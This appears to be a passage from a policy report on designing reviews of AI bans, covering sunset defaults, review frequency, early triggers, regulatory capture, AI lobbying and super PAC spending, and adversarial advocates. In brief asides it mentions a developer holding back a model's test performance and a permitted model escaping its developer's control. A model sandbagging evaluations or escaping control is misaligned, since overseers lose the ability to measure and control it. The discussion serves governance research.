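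If the ban had instead been set to expire on July 1, 2022, unless the state renewed it, Lockport could have turned its cameras back on more than a year before the report appeared. Civil liberties groups would have pressed officials to finish on time. Companies selling the systems would have gained from any delay, and could have caused one by disputing the evidence at length.

Expiry does not guarantee that anyone considers the evidence, either. A few people who control the agenda can end a restriction by inaction as easily as they can preserve one. The 1994 federal ban on many semiautomatic "assault weapons" had a ten-year sunset clause. In March 2004, 52 senators voted to renew it, and President Bush had said he would sign a renewal. House leaders never held a vote, and the ban lapsed that September.

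A good default leaves whoever delays a review worse off. In New York, state officials controlled the timetable, so some form of expiry would have been a useful threat. With an AI ban, the government controls the reviewers' appointments and money, but developers control much of the evidence. The restriction could lapse or loosen if a review is late because the government never filled the panel, but it should continue if the review is late because companies withheld documents. An auditor or a court would have to determine the cause.

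Even a badly behaved government should not cause a ban on uncontrollable systems to lapse by accident, because the public would bear the cost. A drafter could use different defaults according to whether officials could restore the restriction later:

| What goes wrong | A restriction that officials could restore | A ban on systems that nobody could recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The review is late | It lapses after six months unless legislators extend it | It stays, and a second body takes over the review |
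| The reviewers deadlock | It stays for one year while a new panel decides | It stays, and legislators vote on each side's proposal |
| The government ignores the findings | The findings take effect | Legislators must vote within 60 days |

The anti-dumping rules combine expiry with a firm deadline, and officials meet that deadline. The European Commission faced no consequence for lateness and delivered its first review of the AI bans nine months late.

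### How often to review

Annual reviews, as in the EU's AI Act, suit a fast-moving technology but leave little time to collect evidence. The MIRI draft's three-year conferences and the ozone treaty's four-year assessments allow time for proper study, but a rule may be badly out of date by the time anyone examines it.

A cap on training runs shows how quickly this can happen. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The next table takes a model trained at the cap after each interval and shows how much computing power a developer would have needed to match it when the cap was set, as a multiple of the cap.

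| Time since the last review | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 3 years | 5.9 | 23 | 147 |
| 4 years | 11 | 64 | 776 |

At the central estimate, a cap left unchanged for four years ends up permitting models that would have needed 64 times as much computing power at the start. The five-month column may be the better guide, given METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. A three-year review interval is too long for a numerical cap, though it seems moderate for a treaty.

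Full reviews cannot happen every year, though. Australia's cloning panel took six months, the ozone treaty's experts get a year, and New York's technology office took about two and a half years. A panel that had to re-examine an entire ban every year would start each review before anyone could see the effects of the last one, and would have more chances to lift a necessary ban by mistake.

Updating the thresholds and reviewing the restriction itself can happen on different schedules. A small technical staff could recalculate the thresholds every six or twelve months by a published formula, which would lower a cap as training methods improved. The whaling scientists' procedure similarly reduced the catch limit automatically if nobody supplied new surveys. Every three years, a full panel could consider whether the restriction should exist.

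#### Early triggers

Fixed review dates are hard to manipulate, but they don't account for events between reviews. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligent systems a month after a review, patients would wait nearly three years for anyone to consider it. The public would wait just as long for protection if a permitted model escaped its developer's control.

The ozone treaty requires governments to assess its limits at least every four years. A government that wants to act sooner can request an extraordinary meeting, which takes place if a third of the parties support the request within six months. An AI law could similarly let a third of legislators demand an early review. It could perhaps allow only one between scheduled reviews, so that neither side could keep the panel permanently occupied.

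Drafters can also tie a review to a measurement, but the payment board's history shows the risk of relying on a forecast. The expected date of the board's forecast-based trigger moved by four years between one determination and the next, partly because of a change in the target formula that Congress had written into the law years earlier. It would be better to tie an early AI review to something that has already happened, such as a serious incident, confirmation that a banned system exists abroad, or independent tests in which a control method succeeds on several models.

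The list should include events that favor loosening as well as tightening. Whoever measures these events should have no stake in the result, because a developer can hold back a model's performance in a test and an enforcement agency can classify a minor fault as a serious incident. A trigger should only bring a review forward. If it could postpone one, as the payment board's did, a restriction might go unexamined for years.

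### A higher bar for lifting a ban

Many supporters of AI bans think lifting one should be harder than tightening it, because a mistaken release may be permanent. Opponents can answer that a higher bar for loosening makes restrictions accumulate even if reviewers are fair. Suppose ten reviews produce five proposals to tighten and five to loosen, all equally sound. If every tightening passes but only half the loosenings do, there will be five new restrictions and only two or three fewer old ones. Tightening can also be hard to reverse. If a law orders companies to destroy their trained models, or a ban drives researchers into other careers, a later repeal will not bring them back quickly.

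Like the standard of proof, the bar should therefore depend more on whether officials can undo a step than on whether it tightens or loosens restrictions. An ordinary majority could raise a cap for licensed companies, but allowing anyone to download a model above the old cap should require more than an ordinary majority.

Requiring a supermajority is one way to set a higher bar for irreversible steps, but the whaling moratorium shows how it can let a minority keep a restriction indefinitely, whatever the scientists find. Another way is to require two reviews in a row to recommend the same irreversible step. Suppose a panel has a 10% chance of recommending an end to a ban the public still needs, and an 80% chance of recommending an end to one it doesn't. If the panels' errors are independent, requiring two recommendations reduces the chance of ending a needed ban to 1%, but also reduces the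 chance of ending an unneeded one to 64%. If the second panel has the same members and evidence, it will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. It should therefore have new members, run its own tests and report within about a year, to limit how long the extra review can prolong an unneeded ban.

When reviewers discover a new danger, speed matters more than certainty. Legislators could let the review body's findings tighten a rule immediately for, say, 180 days, and require a legislative vote to make the change permanent. The public would be protected while the evidence was still coming in, and a hasty restriction would end unless a majority voted to keep it.

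## Pressure from both sides and the safeguards against it

The more force a review has, the more both supporters and opponents of the ban stand to gain from influencing the reviewers. Even honest reviewers will end up agreeing with one side, and the other side will probably call them captured.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance by getting the government to impose licensing rules that drive out competitors. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) surveyed the research that followed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a definition of capture from that survey that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. This definition is too broad for judging a review, because under it a hospital that changed the reviewers' minds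 with good data would have captured them.

Carpenter and Moss (2013), two scholars of regulation, define capture more narrowly, as what happens when an industry's own efforts repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Carpenter says that proving capture requires an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes Carpenter and Moss's complaint that most people who allege capture never try to establish the cause.

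A decision that benefits one side is weak evidence that the side improperly influenced it. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competitors. Historians long treated this as capture, but Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look found no sign of improper influence by the broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted this decision.

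A panel's recommendation to keep a ban is only weak evidence that campaigners have captured the panel, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the panel is captured, and that a captured panel always recommends keeping the ban. If an honest panel would recommend keeping it 60% of the time, that recommendation raises the chance of capture only to about 29%. It would be a much stronger sign of capture if the panel's draft had recommended loosening the ban and the members had reversed it after private meetings, without citing new evidence.

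The hardest part of applying Carpenter's test to AI is establishing what the public interest is. Across 17 interviews, experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Carpenter's definition also needs widening to cover campaigners and enforcement agencies.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it do more harm than good. Proof of capture alone therefore doesn't show that a ban should end. Suppose the protection from an AI ban is worth $10 billion a year more than the ban costs, but licensed companies have persuaded officials to extend it to harmless rival products, which costs $3 billion a year. The ban is still worth $7 billion a year, so reviewers should remove the extension and keep the rest. If the extension cost $12 billion a year and nobody could remove it separately, they should end the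 ban.

### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted those 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The table lists the channels of influence that interviewees mentioned most often and what each could mean for a review.

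| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it could mean for a review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Companies get reviewers to define the problem as a race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet reviewers and their staff privately |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Reviewers consult researchers who depend on company money or computers |
| Managing information | 9 | Companies withhold unfavorable test results and publicize good ones |
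| Status | 7 | Reviewers defer to famous executives and engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Friendly coverage shapes what reviewers think the public wants |

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel mattered, not how often it changed a policy. Wei and colleagues also did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Experts treated donations as important in only four interviews, an assessment that is now outdated.

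*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by testing the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. The researchers extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups did not cite their own work clearly less often.

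Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone give companies control of the information officials see. But they counted citations and left out reports attached to comments. A company's most valuable knowledge about its models may also be unpublished, so it would not appear as a citation. The result makes it less of a concern that companies will flood a review with information, but it doesn't make them less likely to withhold it.

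Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, they report 249 instances of what they class as capture. They searched news articles about major AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can document attempts at influence, but they rarely show that an attempt changed a rule, so few of these instances would pass Carpenter's test.

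### What each side spends

In the 2026 US midterm elections, two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

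Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks spent $50.7 million of this in the primaries. More than 40% of that was spent for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, slightly more in total than Sledge found. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for either the side that spent more or the case for light regulation. Both sides also spent money on state elections, according to Chenoweth (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

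Spending on AI lobbying is harder to measure because companies report a single total for all the subjects they lobby on. Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each, but nobody can tell how much of Meta's money concerned AI. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

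These figures come from a fight over regulation in general. Public First asks for safeguards, but a ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic's most ambitious work as well as OpenAI's. If reviewers were considering whether to lift such a ban, the donors behind both networks could easily agree that it should be lifted.

Pressure to keep a ban would also come from elsewhere. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, all of whom could lobby an AI regulator. Some of them might support a safety ban because it protects their jobs. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, which could encourage politicians who want to defend a ban.

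### When opposing pressures cancel

Opposing pressures roughly cancel when both camps have similar resources and try to influence the same people about the same decision, as in the earlier calculation for five independent appointers. The pressures don't cancel if developers persuade the staff who draft the question while campaigners concentrate on the members who vote.

Pressures from the two sides also don't cancel out when one side's interest is concentrated and the other's is thinly spread, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965. Suppose a licensing rule earns each of three AI companies an extra $1 billion a year and costs 100 million households $100 each. The households lose $10 billion, over three times what the companies gain. But a company might spend $200 million to defend the rule, while no household would sensibly spend more than $100 to fight it, and each would prefer that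 others fought it instead.

Groups with different motives sometimes want the same thing. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. An AI company with a government charter and a campaigner who fears superintelligence could both ask reviewers to keep newcomers out, which would make support for doing so look broader than it was.

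Wealthy, concentrated interests do not always win, however. According to Moss and Carpenter, the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull found that consumers and other scattered groups are far more able to organize than most people believe, and that their legitimacy gives them influence. Publicity also helps them. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's objections, after the press exposed the contamination at Love Canal.

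The midterms fit this pattern. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. A vote on ending a superintelligence ban would attract similar attention, but a change in how officials count the operations in a training run probably wouldn't, even though a company could gain nearly as much from it. Reviewers therefore need more protection when they make technical decisions that few people notice than when they make prominent ones.

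### The case for paying opposing advocates

A government can also use partisanship. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines when a decision-maker learns more from two people paid to argue opposite cases than from one neutral investigator. Its basic model fits a two-way review quite well.

Suppose reviewers can loosen a ban, tighten it or leave it alone. Strong evidence may exist for loosening, for tightening, for both or for neither. Each search for one kind of evidence costs $1 million and succeeds with probability *x*. If only one kind turns up, the reviewers change the ban in that direction. If both or neither turn up, they leave it alone. The government can't see how hard anyone searches, so it can base rewards only on the decision.

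A reward scheme for investigators cannot sensibly reward a decision to leave the ban alone, since an investigator could earn that reward by doing nothing. It therefore has to reward change. But once a single investigator has found evidence for one side, they have earned the reward, and looking at the other side can only put it at risk, so they stop looking.

Making the investigator start both searches at once doesn't solve the problem. When *x* is 40%, one search produces a change 40% of the time. Because evidence on both sides cancels out, two searches produce a change only 48% of the time, which is 2*x*(1 − *x*). The second search adds just 8 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $12.5 million to justify its $1 million cost. The government pays that reward 48% of the time, so it spends an average of $6 million for $2 million of work.

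Now suppose the government rewards one advocate only if the ban is loosened and another only if it is tightened. If both search, each wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens *x*(1 − *x*), or 24%, of the time. She never wins without searching. A reward of about $4.2 million each is therefore enough to make searching worthwhile, and the two rewards cost the government $2 million on average, the same as the searches themselves.

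| Chance that a search succeeds | Average pay, one investigator | Average pay, two advocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $2.25 million | $2 million |
| 30% | $3.5 million | $2 million |
| 40% | $6 million | $2 million |
| 50% or more | No reward is large enough | $2 million |

The advantage of using advocates comes entirely from how people are rewarded. A salaried scientist who takes pride in being thorough may look at both sides without a bonus, in which case the government doesn't need advocates. But a report that changes the law will do more for a reviewer's career than one that finds the evidence balanced. A government could also try to pay for the evidence itself. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to allow this and concludes that partisans still cost less than impartial agents.

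#### Hidden evidence and unequal budgets

An advocate has a strong reason to hide evidence that damages her own side. This does little harm if her opponent can find the same evidence in a public record, but an AI developer may have the only copy. If a company runs ten safety tests and its model fails three, its advocate can present only the seven passes, and the other side may never learn that there were ten tests. Adversarial procedures therefore work best when companies must register tests in advance, so that reviewers can count any missing result against the company. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) consider two further remedies in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*: bonuses for experts who report evidence and a ban on their later joining the regulated firm.

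Advocates must also disagree with each other. *Searching for evidence* (Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach, 2019) notes in its survey of the field that economists have shown a second expert helps a decision-maker only if the two experts have opposed aims. If a ban stops both OpenAI and Google, hearing from Google after OpenAI would add little.

Gössl and colleagues examined what happens when one side has much more to gain. In their model, a firm and a regulator can each investigate up to three topics. The firm investigates all three, and the regulator may investigate none because it has too little chance of winning. Suppose each side has a 25% chance of finding useful evidence on any topic, and winning is worth nine times as much to the regulator as one investigation costs. Under the conditions that Kusterer derived for the model in a doctoral dissertation, the regulator investigates nothing when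 three topics are allowed. If the limit is lowered to two, it is willing to investigate both, because the firm has fewer chances to outscore it.

The decision-maker can therefore learn more from a narrower inquiry. But somebody has to choose which topic to drop, and a developer would gladly drop the danger of losing control, while a campaigner would gladly drop forgone benefits. Giving both advocates the same public budget is a better remedy if the government can afford it, though it won't make them fully equal because a developer can add its own money and staff.

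#### What experiments have found

*Conflicting tasks and moral hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) reports a laboratory test of the incentive problem with 474 participants. Some played merchants and others played sales agents for two products, where promoting one hurt sales of the other. A single agent responsible for both products promoted both significantly less often than two agents with one product each. But generous merchants often got one agent to promote both, and hiring two agents was slightly less profitable on average. The experiment supports the theory's account of why one person neglects one of two conflicting tasks, though none of the participants had to find evidence.

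Older experiments resembled a review more closely. In 1973 E. Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker had law students buy facts about a legal case. Students who represented one client bought more facts when the early ones hurt that client's case. The judge therefore heard a more evenly balanced case than the full set of facts justified. In a review, two equally good teams could likewise make the evidence look balanced when it strongly favors one side.

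In 2000, Michael Block and colleagues compared procedures for exposing a hidden fact. Questioning by a neutral judge worked better when only one party knew the fact, but questioning by an opponent worked better when the opponent had some hint of it. This suggests that in AI reviews, advocates are useful for arguing about published research, while neutral inspectors should look for whatever only the developer knows.

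Bringing opponents together doesn't necessarily make them agree. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spend eight weeks examining each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants did identify some developments that would change their minds. Reviewers could use developments like these to choose what to measure before the next review.

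Evidence from real policy disputes is scarce. In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court" in which opposing scientists would question each other before neutral judges. A presidential task force recommended testing the idea in 1976, but the federal government never set up such a court.

### Publishing reasons, dissents, data and contacts

Outsiders can detect undue influence only if they can see how reviewers reached their conclusion. *A Model of PO Management* mentions the usual argument for secrecy, which is that it protects the integrity of decisions while officials are still making them. Evidence from the US Federal Reserve partly supports this. In 1993 the Fed agreed to publish transcripts of its interest rate meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement in the meetings. Stephen Hansen, Michael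 McMahon and Andrea Prat found that newer members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and they judged the overall effect to be positive.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the reviewers' reasons, votes and evidence but keep their drafting discussions private. The reasons should cover the strongest evidence against the panel's conclusion, because a captured panel will find that part the hardest to write convincingly.

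Signed dissents make it harder for a majority to ignore the law or the facts. In 1998 Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller reported that US appeals court panels were more likely to follow a Supreme Court doctrine on deferring to agencies when the judges came from both parties. They attributed this to the minority judge's ability to expose the majority. This is only indirect evidence for a review body, because appeals judges have tenure for life. A reviewer whom a minister can dismiss, like the members of the US vaccine committee, takes a real risk by signing a dissent, so protection from removal matters more if the law requires signatures.

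Open data let critics redo a review's calculations, as they could with South Australia's crop figures, but somebody has to check that the files are complete. When Andrew Chang and Phillip Li tried to reproduce 67 published economics papers in 2015, they obtained the main results of only 22 without the authors' help. A review body should pay an outside team to rerun its calculations before it publishes them.

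A contact register lists who met the reviewers, when, and about what. Wei and colleagues report that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Critics could calculate this figure only because the Commission keeps a register, but the register did not by itself prevent the imbalance. A register should also name whoever pays for a visitor's work, because the visitor could come from a company that nobody has heard of. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) relays Sledge's finding that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

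#### Secret and hazardous material

Some of the best evidence in an AI review will be unsafe to publish, such as a method for getting around a model's controls or an intelligence report on a foreign laboratory. But officials and companies have reason to exaggerate this danger, because secrecy also hides weak arguments. The people who want a passage removed should therefore not make the final decision. A judge or a separate security officer could make it instead, and the published version should state what kind of evidence is missing.

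British courts have a partial solution for evidence that the government won't show to the other party. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret material and challenges it on that party's behalf. An AI review could clear one technical expert from each camp to do the same. A well-known weakness of the British system is that special advocates normally can't discuss the case with the people they represent once they have seen the secret evidence. A cleared engineer would likewise be unable to ask colleagues whether a secret test was any good, but that is still better than leaving the evidence to an agency that wants a particular answer.

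### Four designs under attack

The table compares four complete designs. All four bodies have the same budget and power to demand documents, so the differences come from their structure. A single minister appoints the expert panel, and nobody has to respond to its report. A hostile legislature is one that wants to defeat the review, whether it favors or opposes the ban. Judgements marked "evidence" are based on cases or experiments, and those marked "reasoning" are based on argument or calculation.

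| Design | Captured appointer | Withheld evidence | Deliberate delay | Hostile legislature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert advisory panel | Very weak: a minister can replace everyone, as at the US vaccine committee (evidence) | Weak: no member has a special reason to look for what is missing (reasoning) | Weak: officials in Brussels and New York paid no penalty for late reviews (evidence) | Weak: legislators can ignore it, as states did with licensing reviews (evidence) |
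| Multi-appointer commission with a duty to respond | Fairly strong, but only if the appointers are independent of each other (reasoning) | Moderate: a standing body can publicize a refusal and ask again (reasoning) | Moderate: fixed dates keep Britain's climate advice and replies on schedule, but ministers can still act slowly (evidence) | Moderate: British governments accepted long-term targets more readily than immediate measures (evidence) |
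| Opposing advocates before a lay panel | Moderate: a lottery protects the panel, but an appointer can choose a feeble advocate (reasoning) | Good if the opponent has a hint of the evidence, poor otherwise (evidence, from a laboratory) | Weak: the side that likes the current rule can prolong the argument (reasoning) | Uncertain: Ireland's assembly led to a referendum, but its parliament had asked for advice (evidence, one case) |
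| Binding commission with expiry by default | Very weak: captured reviewers can change the law themselves (reasoning) | Weak: developers can withhold results and wait for the ban to lapse (reasoning) | Strong against the ban's supporters, weak against its opponents, as the lapse of the US assault weapons ban showed (evidence) | Weak: legislators can let the ban expire or abolish the commission, as Congress did with the Medicare payment board (evidence) |

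Most of the entries marked "evidence" depend on one or two cases from other fields, and a different case could change them.

A drafter can combine these designs. A multi-appointer commission could fund two opposing teams from its own budget and question them in public, while neutral inspectors examined the developers' private records. The commission would then benefit from both teams' search for evidence without depending on a lay panel to judge technical disputes. But if the commission chose the teams, members who leaned one way could hire a strong team for that side and a weak one for the other. Each camp should therefore nominate its own team, and the commission should be able to reject a nominee only if it publishes its reason.
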